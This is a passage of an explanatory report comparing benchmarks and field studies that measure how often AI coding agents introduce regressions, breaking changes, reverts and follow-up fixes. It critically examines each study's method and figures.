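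Reading code is less reliable for predicting exactly what it will do. *SWE-Bench+* illustrates its "incorrect" category with an issue that asked for a way to go backwards through Django's `OrderedSet`, which stores its items as dictionary keys. The paper says the agent's patch gives entirely different output from the reference patch because it reverses only the keys, while the reference patch reverses the whole dictionary. But reversing a dictionary in Python returns its keys in reverse order, so the two patches, as the paper describes them, return the same items, which the researchers could have discovered by running both.

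Maintainers miss regressions in human code too. SymPy's maintainers merged the fix that made an empty tuple print as the invalid `(,)`, an error that any test printing an empty tuple would have caught. A test run can cover hundreds of functions that a reviewer would never open. To catch the broken links in django-11276, a reviewer would have had to remember that `urlize()` depended on the old output of `escape()`, even though the agent's patch does not change `urlize()`.

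### FrontierCode: maintainers write the criteria in advance

Asking maintainers to review every new agent's patches would be slow and expensive. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, instead has maintainers write down what they would require of a patch, then uses those requirements to grade any number of agents automatically. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the resulting benchmark, which has 150 tasks from 36 repositories. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task.

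They divide their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a patch, and non-blockers, such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. The grading combines several methods:

- Hidden tests check the requested behavior. For some tasks, a language model first adapts the tests or the code so that a different function name doesn't cause a failure.
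- A shell command checks for regressions, and also for build and style errors. The patch passes if the command finishes without reporting an error.
- The agent's own tests must fail on the old program, which shows that they detect the original problem.
- Limits on which files a patch may change, and by how much, catch unnecessary edits.
- A language model judges code quality against written instructions.

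Each task's author also tries to get a deliberately wrong solution past the criteria, then writes a valid alternative solution to see whether the criteria reject it.

If the regression command runs only the project's existing tests, it will still miss untested behavior. The published scores don't show how many patches failed this check.

A patch can score zero without breaking anything. One task was to write a helper function that prints every warning in a C++ program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is exactly what the maintainer wanted, but the patch fails a blocker because the lines of a warning could end up in different places if someone later changed the helper.

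Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, largely keeps this method but has larger tasks and 43 percent more blocking criteria. Some of these criteria check for "thoroughness", meaning that a patch meets requirements an agent should be able to infer from the instructions and the existing code. For example, an agent that fixes a bug in one place should also fix the same bug in parallel code. Cognition says these criteria catch patches that leave or introduce serious functional flaws, so they count incomplete fixes together with regressions.

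| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

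In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a higher score of 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are not merge rates, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. The share of mergeable patches is therefore at least as high as the score.

Cognition has a stake in the ranking because it trains one of the eight models (Cognition, *Introducing SWE-2*, 2026), though that model fell from third place to sixth in the new version. Cognition said when it launched the benchmark that it had no plans to publish the tasks, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how well the criteria detect regressions.

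Cognition's audits show that a maintainer's approval does not guarantee correct code. They often found unusual cases that the projects' merged solutions handled badly, and one found a security vulnerability in merged code. The reference solution now differs from the accepted pull request in 80 percent of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks.

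## Regressions over a series of requests

Once a maintainer merges a patch, later changes build on it. The studies so far graded a single patch and then discarded it, which hides damage in two ways. First, an untested fault may do no visible harm until another request depends on the broken behavior. In the `page_count` example, people might not notice that Patch A removes the "no results" page until someone asks for spelling suggestions on it. Second, a small chance of breaking something with each request becomes a large one over many requests.

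Agents can do much worse when each task builds on their own earlier work. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of continuous development, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2 percent on scikit-learn when it did the tasks independently and 21.1 percent when it did them continuously. In *EvoWeb* (2026), agents extended 32 web applications over 320 requests, and runtime errors became more frequent as the requests accumulated. But a falling score could mean either that later changes broke something that worked or that they ran into a fault left by an earlier change.

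### How BOBA-Bench grades a chain

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, designed a benchmark that tells the two apart. BOBA-Bench has 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. It works like this:

1. Find consecutive commits that changed both code and tests. Keep them as a request if they include at least one fail-to-pass test.
2. Have a language model write the request from the new tests, without the developers' code. Three models from different companies must accept the wording.
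3. Join 20 successive requests into a chain. Keep the chain only if the developers' own patches pass every test at every step.
4. Give the agent one request in a fresh conversation, on the code it left after the previous request.
5. After it submits, run the project's original tests and the hidden tests of every request so far. Run them on the code as it was before the submission and as it is after.
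6. Move on to the next request whatever the result. Never tell the agent the result, or that it is working on a chain.

The double run in step 5 gives four outcomes of interest:

| Before the submission | After it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier test passed | It fails | Regression |
| An earlier test failed | It still fails | Carried failure |
| An earlier test failed | It passes | Repair |
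| The new request's test failed | It still fails | Miss |

The grader stops requiring a test to pass once the developers have changed the behavior it checks, so agents are not penalized for changes that a later request calls for.

Cuadron and Gupta ran ten models, with eight attempts at each chain, and report three main measures:

- chain completion = attempts whose final code passes every test / all attempts
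- strict completion = attempts with no miss and no regression at any request / all attempts
- regression rate = attempts with a regression at any request, repaired later or not / all attempts

| Model | Chain completion | Strict completion | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
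| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

The averages are 51 percent for chain completion, just under 40 percent for strict completion and 35 percent for the regression rate. Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 both completed about 51 percent of chains, but Fable 5 broke a passing test in 40.5 percent of its attempts and GLM-5.3 in 30.1 percent.

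These high rates per chain come from low rates per request. In the models' first attempts, 1,403 of 55,545 requests, or 2.5 percent, led to a regression. That is below the roughly 7 percent that PatchDiff's results imply for single patches, but Cuadron and Gupta rely on the developers' tests, which they note probably miss some regressions.

The same arithmetic explains strict completion. At each request, a Claude Opus 5.5 chain with no faults so far has about a 2.8 percent chance of its first miss or regression. Over 20 requests, that leaves 0.972²⁰, or 57 percent, of chains without a fault, close to the 55.7 percent observed for first attempts. The model would look nearly faultless in a test of one request because such a test can't show how these faults accumulate.

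### Failures that later requests inherit

A benchmark that only asked whether all tests pass after each request would blame many requests for faults they did not cause. Cuadron and Gupta sorted every graded request from the first attempts:

| Result of the request | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Everything passes | 73.0% |
| New failure, nothing carried | 5.2% |
| Carried failure, nothing new | 18.3% |
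| Both | 3.4% |

About two-thirds of the requests that ended with a failing test had caused no new failure. Agents seldom repaired earlier failures. Of 12,401 tests that failed at some point, only 27 percent passed again later in the chain.

An unrepaired fault also makes the next request harder. New failures occurred at 6.6 percent of requests that started from sound code and 15.8 percent of those that started with a carried failure. Part of that gap arises because difficult chains collect more failures of both kinds. For a fairer comparison, Cuadron and Gupta took requests that followed a miss and had the same model attempt them from the developers' code instead:

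| Share of attempts that failed the new request's own tests | After the agent's miss | From the developers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two are clear.

Agents' code might also be harder to build on even when it works. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* with 100 series of three tasks each. They used five agent systems and two models, and ran the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the agent's own. That gave 1,996 pairs of runs.

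| Starting code written by the agent | Pairs | Fully successful from the developers' code | Fully successful from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier task's tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

A run was fully successful if it passed the tests for the new task and all earlier tasks. When the agent's earlier work passed its tests, building on it had no measurable disadvantage. Cuadron and Gupta likewise found that models did about as well on their own verified code as on developers' code, with an average drop of one percentage point. Most of the harm therefore comes from uncaught mistakes rather than from correct but awkward code.

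In the runs that started from developers' code, agents solved the new task about 46 percent of the time, but solved it and kept every earlier test passing only 33.6 percent of the time. The developers' code passed all the earlier tests, so the agents must have broken at least one in about a quarter of the runs that solved the task, a rate the paper doesn't report. That is about ten times BOBA-Bench's 2.5 percent of requests. The studies used different models and tests, and Pan and colleagues do not classify these failures, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

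### Agents mostly break their own earlier work

Cuadron and Gupta also examined why requests failed, using all 4,787 requests that had a miss or a regression in the first attempts. One model assigned a cause to each, and a second model reran the cases that the first could not classify or had marked as possibly caused by the tests.

Under the final labels, regressions make up 31 percent of all new failures. They are the most common cause of the first new failure in a chain, at 48 percent. Later failures are more often misses, and only 23 percent are regressions.

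The labels are only indicative, because two models chose the same cause in just 55 percent of cases in an earlier test of the method. However, the test results alone give similar figures. A previously passing test broke in 29 percent of all new failures and 44 percent of first failures. The second model attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures to the tests themselves, so some of the remaining damage may also come from unfair tests.

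The first model's labels include 1,251 regressions in which a previously passing test broke. In 1,111 of these (89 percent), the agent broke a hidden test of one of its own earlier requests. In another 126 (10 percent), it broke only the project's original tests. A benchmark that grades a single patch on developers' code cannot record regressions of the first kind, because the code contains no earlier work by the agent.

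A chain from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs, shows how this happens. Request 8 was for three decorators, which are short labels placed above a function. Two of them had to register the function as a command when used alone. GPT-5.6 Sol implemented this correctly. Request 9 was to let all three decorators work together on one function, and it did not mention using them alone.

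In the new conversation, the agent looked for existing behavior to preserve. It saw in the project's history that the latest commit had added the decorators, and concluded that nobody depended on them yet. It rewrote two of them so that they no longer registered anything by themselves. The new test passed, but two tests from request 8 failed. Agents passed request 9 in only 12 of 24 graded attempts, so the request's wording may have encouraged the mistake.

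The agent's own tests rarely prevent such damage. Agents ran tests before 97 percent of submissions, but they had no access to the hidden tests for earlier requests, which are never added to the repository. Agents were also instructed not to modify existing tests. In most projects, developers merge new tests along with the change they check, so an agent could run them before submitting later work. BOBA-Bench may therefore overstate how often agents would break tested behavior in such projects.

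In one case, the lack of up-to-date tests helped cause a regression. An early request for lkml, a library that reads and writes data-modeling files, changed how the library writes names. The hidden tests reflected the change, but the visible ones still checked for the old format. Two requests later, Claude Fable 5 saw the visible tests fail, assumed the library was wrong and restored the old format.

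### What a repair round fixes and breaks

Cuadron and Gupta then added a single round of feedback after each request except the last. If tests were failing, the agent received a message saying only that verification had failed, and it could try once to repair the code in a fresh conversation. The next request followed whether or not the repair worked.

With an extra round, chain completion rose for all ten models, by 1 to 22 percentage points. The regression rate also rose for all ten, by 3 to 9 points, though only four of those increases were statistically clear. The two rates can both rise because the agent may fix or break code in the extra round. The regression rate includes damage that the agent later repaired, so the increase does not mean that more chains ended in a broken state.

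Agents seem more likely to break something during a repair when they start without a memory of the original work. In a separate experiment, some agents received false alarms about correct submissions. GPT-5.6 Sol broke something in 7.0 percent of these unnecessary repair rounds when each round began in a fresh conversation, and in 1.4 percent when the original conversation continued. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were about 4 and 1.7 percent.

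With more detailed feedback, the agent repaired more failures but also broke passing tests more often. When Claude Opus 5.5 received the names of the failing tests, it repaired 44.5 percent of the failures in one round, compared with 16.8 percent after the bare message. It broke a passing test in 12.0 percent of rounds, compared with 7.2 percent after the bare message. A team that asks an agent to fix a failure should rerun all the earlier tests afterwards, not only the one that failed.

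### Why FeatureArc reports so few regressions

*FEATUREARC*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026, not the PatchDiff group), seems to find the opposite of BOBA-Bench. They divided each of 73 features, from 53 repositories in four programming languages, into 2 to 10 stages, 3.6 on average. Ten agents built each feature stage by stage in one persistent session, with no feedback from the hidden tests. Only 3.3 percent of the runs whose finished feature worked had broken earlier behavior, and the paper calls regression uncommon.

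That figure leaves out most of the runs. The finished feature worked, with nothing else broken, in only 28.5 percent of the 730 runs. The published percentages imply these counts:

| State of the new feature at the end | Runs | Runs that failed tests of existing behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 215 | 7 (3.3%) |
| Does not work | 515 | 74 (14.4%) |
| All | 730 | 81 (11.1%) |

Agents damaged existing behavior in about one run in nine. Most of that damage occurred in runs that also failed to deliver the feature, which the 3.3 percent rate excludes. The lower rate is useful for judging the remaining risk after confirming that a new feature works, but it doesn't measure how often agents break existing behavior overall.

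The tests of existing behavior also cover only what worked before the first stage. If an agent breaks its first stage while building the third, the paper counts the damage separately, as in-chain regression. This measure counts runs in which every stage passed its new tests when the agent finished it, but the complete feature failed at the end. The rate is 7.3 percent. In-chain regression is the closer match to BOBA-Bench, where nine in ten regressions involve the agent's work on earlier requests.

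A third figure comes from FeatureLoop, a benchmark by a largely overlapping team. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 61 tasks, again in a persistent session, but this time told the agents about failures. Of the requirements that had passed and were checked again, 11.4 percent later failed.

| Measure | Result | Counted out of | Which earlier behavior | When |
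|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOBA-Bench, regression rate | 22.9–42.8% | All attempts | The original program and earlier requests | After every request |
| FeatureArc, pure regression | 3.3% | Runs whose new feature works | The original program | At the end |
| FeatureArc, in-chain regression | 7.3% | Runs whose every stage passed its new tests | Earlier stages | At the end |
| FeatureLoop | 11.4% | Requirements that had passed and were checked again | Earlier requests | At later stages |

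The length of the chains may explain much of the remaining gap. If an agent had BOBA-Bench's 2.5 percent chance of causing a regression at each request, it would cause at least one regression in about 9 percent of chains with 3.6 requests (1 − 0.975³·⁶), which is close to FeatureArc's 7.3 percent. The calculation is rough because FeatureArc's stages are large, with a median of 426 changed lines, and the first stage has no earlier stage for an agent to break. BOBA-Bench also counts damage that the agent repairs before the end, while FeatureArc checks only the final code.

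Memory probably helps FeatureArc's agents too, since each session contains the earlier requests. In earlier BOBA-Bench runs, which kept each chain in one conversation, Claude Fable 5 passed every request in 184 of 280 chains, compared with 102 when it had fresh conversations. GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol also did better in one conversation, by 32 to 45 chains. These totals reflect misses as well as regressions, and the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways.

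Wang, Wu and colleagues report that, even with a persistent session, agents overlooked the earlier error in 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failed one. Agents passed the new tests in 70.2 percent of stages after a success and 22.6 percent after a failure. Three models labeled the failed later stages and traced 72.9 percent of them at least partly to an earlier defect. Under BOBA-Bench's definitions, many of these defects would be misses or carried failures rather than regressions, because the behavior had never worked. FeatureArc and BOBA-Bench both find that agents build on their own undetected mistakes. They differ mainly in which runs, tests and points in time they use to count new breakage.

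### Regressions under repeated feedback

In BOBA-Bench and FeatureArc, agents normally get no information about failures. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) instead gives agents the failing tests after every round, much as a continuous-integration service would. It has 100 tasks from 68 Python repositories. In each task, the agent starts from an old version of a project and works toward a version that is on average 233 days and 71 commits newer.

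One agent, the architect, reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements. A second agent, the programmer, changes the code to meet them. An outside system then runs the tests again, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 iterations. The same model normally plays both roles. The study measures stability as follows:

- zero-regression rate = tasks in which no passing test ever failed / all tasks

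The study covers 20 models from eight families: Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, Qwen, MiniMax and Doubao. Most had a zero-regression rate below 0.25, so they broke something in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both from the Claude Opus series, exceeded 0.5.

The zero-regression rate is a demanding measure, since a task fails it if even one test breaks in any iteration. Over 20 iterations, a 6.7 percent chance of a regression in each would reduce the rate to 0.25. Flaky tests could also lower it, and the paper describes no step to remove them.

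The instructions also forbid both agents from running any tests, so the low rates do not show how often agents cause regressions in normal use. The models are older than those in BOBA-Bench and FeatureArc.

Chen, Xu and colleagues also found that regressions became more frequent over the iterations for 12 of the 20 models. For 11 of the 20, later regressions affected a smaller part of the test suite. The researchers suggest that models meet the easy requirements first and then use trial and error on the hard ones, which would make later edits break something more often but affect less of the program. Most of the improvement came in the first four iterations, which fits this explanation.

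The setup offers two further explanations. The architect's instructions prioritize errors that stop tests from loading and low-level code that other parts of the program share. A mistake in such code can break many tests at once, so early regressions would tend to be large. Stronger models also finish some tasks early, which leaves harder tasks in the later iterations. The regression rate could rise even if the agents were no more careless.

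The trends are weak. If each model were equally likely to show a rise or a fall, the chance of at least 12 of 20 showing a rise would be about one in four.

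## Breaking changes and reverts in real pull requests

In a real project, unlike in a benchmark, other programs may already depend on the code an agent edits. People also choose which tasks to give the agent, and reviewers may ask for changes before they merge its work. Several 2026 studies looked for damage under these conditions. Most of them use AIDev, a dataset of GitHub pull requests by OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Its agent pull requests end in mid-2025, so results from it may not apply to current agents.

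### Detecting a breaking change from the code

A breaking change alters a program's public interface in a way that can stop existing code from working. Renaming `page_count`, for example, would break every page that calls it. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, compared how often agents and people make such changes in Python projects. Their method works as follows:

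1. Select pull requests labeled as features, bug fixes, performance improvements, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) or chores (routine upkeep). This leaves 4,798 of 7,191 agent pull requests and 1,026 of 1,402 human ones.
2. Split them into file patches, each of which is the change that one commit makes to one file. Drop tests, examples and anything else outside the core Python source.
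3. Rebuild each changed section of code as it was before and after the commit, and parse both versions into syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code.
4. Compare the trees using 17 patterns, such as a removed function or a changed parameter. Flag the file patch if any pattern matches.

Ferdous and colleagues call the results "potential" breaking changes because they did not check whether anyone used the old interface. Two of them reviewed 94 detections by hand, and one confirmed 90 and the other 88. They did not review unflagged patches, so the number of breaking changes the detector missed is unknown.

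| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| File patches flagged | 805 of 23,333 (3.45%) | 2,733 of 36,991 (7.40%) |
| Pull requests with a flagged file patch | 11.3% | 21.18% |
| Rate for features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Rate for bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Rate for performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Rate for refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Rate for chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |

The "risky maintainers" in the title are agents doing maintenance work, meaning refactoring and chores. Agents also had a higher rate than people on performance improvements, which the paper counts as building. The overall rate was 2.62 percent for Codex, 3.04 for Copilot, 4.09 for Devin, 4.20 for Cursor and 5.10 for Claude Code.

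### Are agents really safer builders?

The two groups did different work. Features are the only human task with a rate above 5.32 percent, so they must make up at least 85 percent of the human file patches to bring the overall rate to 7.40 percent. The human rates for the other four tasks therefore come from at most about 5,500 file patches, which makes the difference between the groups in maintenance work less certain.

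Human pull requests were also much larger, averaging about 36 file patches compared with 5 for agents. The published rates imply that an affected human pull request contains around ten flagged file patches, while an affected agent pull request contains one or two. A few very large human pull requests could therefore account for much of the gap at the file-patch level, just as two tasks dominated the test-level results in *TDAD*. Counting affected pull requests instead of file patches reduces this problem, but a larger pull request still has more chances to break something.

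Even within one type of task, agents may get easier work or work that mostly adds new code. Reworking an existing function is more likely to break an interface than adding a new one. Microsoft says in a March 2026 post about its .NET platform that its developers give Copilot more narrowly defined tasks and keep the complex work that requires judgment for themselves. Ferdous and colleagues report separate rates for each task type but do not adjust the comparison for the mix of tasks, the size of the changes or the repository.

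The rates also include deliberate breaking changes, because the detector flags the removal of an old function even when developers planned it, perhaps after warning users for a year. People with authority over a project probably make more of these decisions than agents do, which would raise the human rate without any accidental damage. The paper also mentions no filter for merged pull requests, so some of the flagged changes may never have reached users.

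The detector would also miss most of the damage described in earlier sections. Patch A breaks the empty search without changing the name or parameters of `page_count`. Trae's change to `escape()` broke links in Django, and it also left the function's name and parameters unchanged. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than its title makes. In this sample, agents changed interfaces less often than people overall, but more often during maintenance.

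### What happens to reverts when output doubles

Automated checks stop some damage before anyone merges it. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests and found that most merged ones had few or no failed checks, while unmerged ones more often had several. The damage that remains in merged code is therefore mostly what the checks did not catch. A revert, which is a change that undoes an earlier one, is one sign of such damage.

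In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the study. This is not the share that developers later reverted, because He and colleagues did not trace each revert to the change it undid. They also estimated how each developer's output changed with AI use:

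| Type of pull request | Growth per developer at April 2026 levels of AI use |
|---|---|
| All | 1.8 times |
| Features | 2.1 times |
| Bug fixes | 2.6 times |
| Reverts | 1.4 times |

Developers therefore made more reverts than before, but reverts grew more slowly than total output. The faster growth in bug fixes could mean that AI helped developers clear old faults or that it introduced new ones. He and colleagues had no issue-tracker data to distinguish between these explanations.

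They checked whether developers opened more bug fixes after merging AI-written work. Within a week, fixes by the same author in the same repository were 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-labeled pull requests than after others. New features were also 4.8 points more common, which suggests that these authors were simply busier. The check is too coarse to detect a small rise in regressions, because about 45 percent of pull requests were followed by such a fix within a week, whether or not the two were related. It also misses fixes by colleagues.

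Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. If weaker review had let many more serious faults through, reverts should have risen. He and colleagues reasonably treat the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower or less visible damage.

### Counting merged changes that developers later reverted

Microsoft's post gives an actual revert rate for dotnet/runtime, the core .NET repository. From May 2025 to March 2026, developers merged 535 of Copilot's pull requests and later reverted 3 of them (0.6 percent). They reverted 33 of the 4,251 other merged pull requests (0.8 percent). Microsoft does not consider the difference meaningful. With only three reverts, Copilot's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 percent to 1.6 percent, which is about twice the rate for the other pull requests.

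The comparison group includes 666 pull requests from bots, and the post suggests that most of the team's other work now also involves AI. Developers requested 59 percent of the agent's pull requests in the last three months of the ten-month period, which left less time for anyone to find faults in them. Two-thirds of the lines in the agent's merged pull requests were test code, compared with half in a sample of human ones, and test code is less likely to break the product.

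*When AI Code Doesn't Stick* (Oukay, Begoug and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure: 2.66 percent of 33,580 agent pull requests contained a commit that reverted earlier work. The rate ranged from 0.7 percent for Codex to 7.6 percent for Copilot. This is a different measure, because a reverting commit can undo part of a pull request before anyone merges it. The paper also classifies the reasons for 500 reverting commits. The largest category, at 22.33 percent, combines unintended side effects with overengineering, so the share due to regressions is unknown.

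Merged changes can be harmful even when few are reverted. Developers revert a harmful change when someone notices the damage and reverting is easier than fixing the code. Suppose that months after Patch A is merged, users report that the "no results" page is missing. Other code may depend on the patch by then, so a developer would probably restore the minimum of one page in a new pull request. A revert rate doesn't count this kind of repair, called fixing forward, or damage that nobody reports. It also includes some reverts that have nothing to do with broken code.

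### Following merged pull requests to their fixes

The most informative post-merge study counts these later fixes. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, took merged pull requests from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars and put them through these steps:

1. Find every later pull request in the dataset that is labeled as a fix and that developers merged into the same repository within 30 days.
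2. Keep it as a candidate if it edits at least one of the same files. Ignore files that change in nearly every pull request, such as changelogs.
3. Have two people judge 50 pairs on whether the later pull request fixes something that the earlier one introduced. They agreed on 45.
4. Have Claude Opus 4.8 judge the other 4,716 pairs. In a recheck of 100 pairs, a person agreed with 54 of the 60 fixes the model had identified.

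| Same observation period | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by a candidate fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Followed by a verified fix | 74 (3.68%) | 95 (2.34%) |

Projects differ in how quickly they fix faults, so Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents and people within each of the 218 repositories that had both. For repository i, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the agent pull requests with and without a verified fix, cᵢ and dᵢ the same for people, and nᵢ the total. The combined odds ratio is then:

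- odds ratio = Σ(aᵢdᵢ / nᵢ) / Σ(bᵢcᵢ / nᵢ)

The result is 1.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.39. Without accounting for repository, it is about 1.6, so differences between projects explain little of the gap. Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week.

A verified fix is stronger evidence of a fault than a revert rate, but the fault may not be a regression. The later pull request might finish an incomplete fix or repair a new feature that never worked. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the type or size of the task. Some developers may merge an agent's first attempt quickly and correct it in a second pull request, whereas a person would have corrected it before merging.

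A larger problem is that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could find only fixes that were in AIDev. AIDev contains only a curated selection of human pull requests, and their study included 5,044 merged ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) collected about 211,000 closed pull requests not attributed to agents from just 489 Python projects. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore probably missed many fixes by people.

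If the dataset is missing fixes written by people, agents would look worse by comparison, because people wrote 89 percent of the fixes found for human work but only 27 percent of those found for agent work, where the same agent usually made the repair. If the dataset contained only half of the fixes by people, adding the rest would reduce the odds ratio from 1.62 to roughly 1.1. The study therefore shows that at least a few percent of merged agent pull requests soon need a fix, but not whether they need one more often than human pull requests do.

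### Tracing bugs back to their source

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from fixes back to the changes that caused the bugs. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones from the same repositories and periods. They searched for commits with words such as "bug" or "fix" in their messages, then used the standard SZZ algorithm to find which earlier commits had last edited the lines each fix changed.

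The study divided each project's history of agent use into four periods. In every period, agent pull requests were less likely than human ones to contain a commit that SZZ flagged as introducing a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period, and it was very small.

The tracing is unreliable, however. In an earlier evaluation, the same software found 67 percent of the commits at fault, but only 39 percent of the commits it flagged were at fault. Errors this large could hide a real difference between agents and people.

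SZZ also tends to miss collateral regressions in code that the agent did not edit. To repair the links in django-11276, a developer would change `urlize()`, so SZZ would attribute the regression to whoever had last edited that function, not the agent that changed `escape()`. The method in *Who Finishes the Job?* could catch this case because both functions are in the same file. But it would miss a repair to Patch A that edited only the search page.

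Such choices can change a study's conclusion. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) used a single dataset to rerun five published designs for studying merged agent code, and a single change in method altered the result of each. One of the original studies, by Xia and Miller, had found that agent code received bug-fixing changes at 1.49 times the rate of human code. In the rerun, that result depended on how bug-fixing commits were identified. Keyword rules scored 0.38 for agreement with human labels and language models scored about 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.
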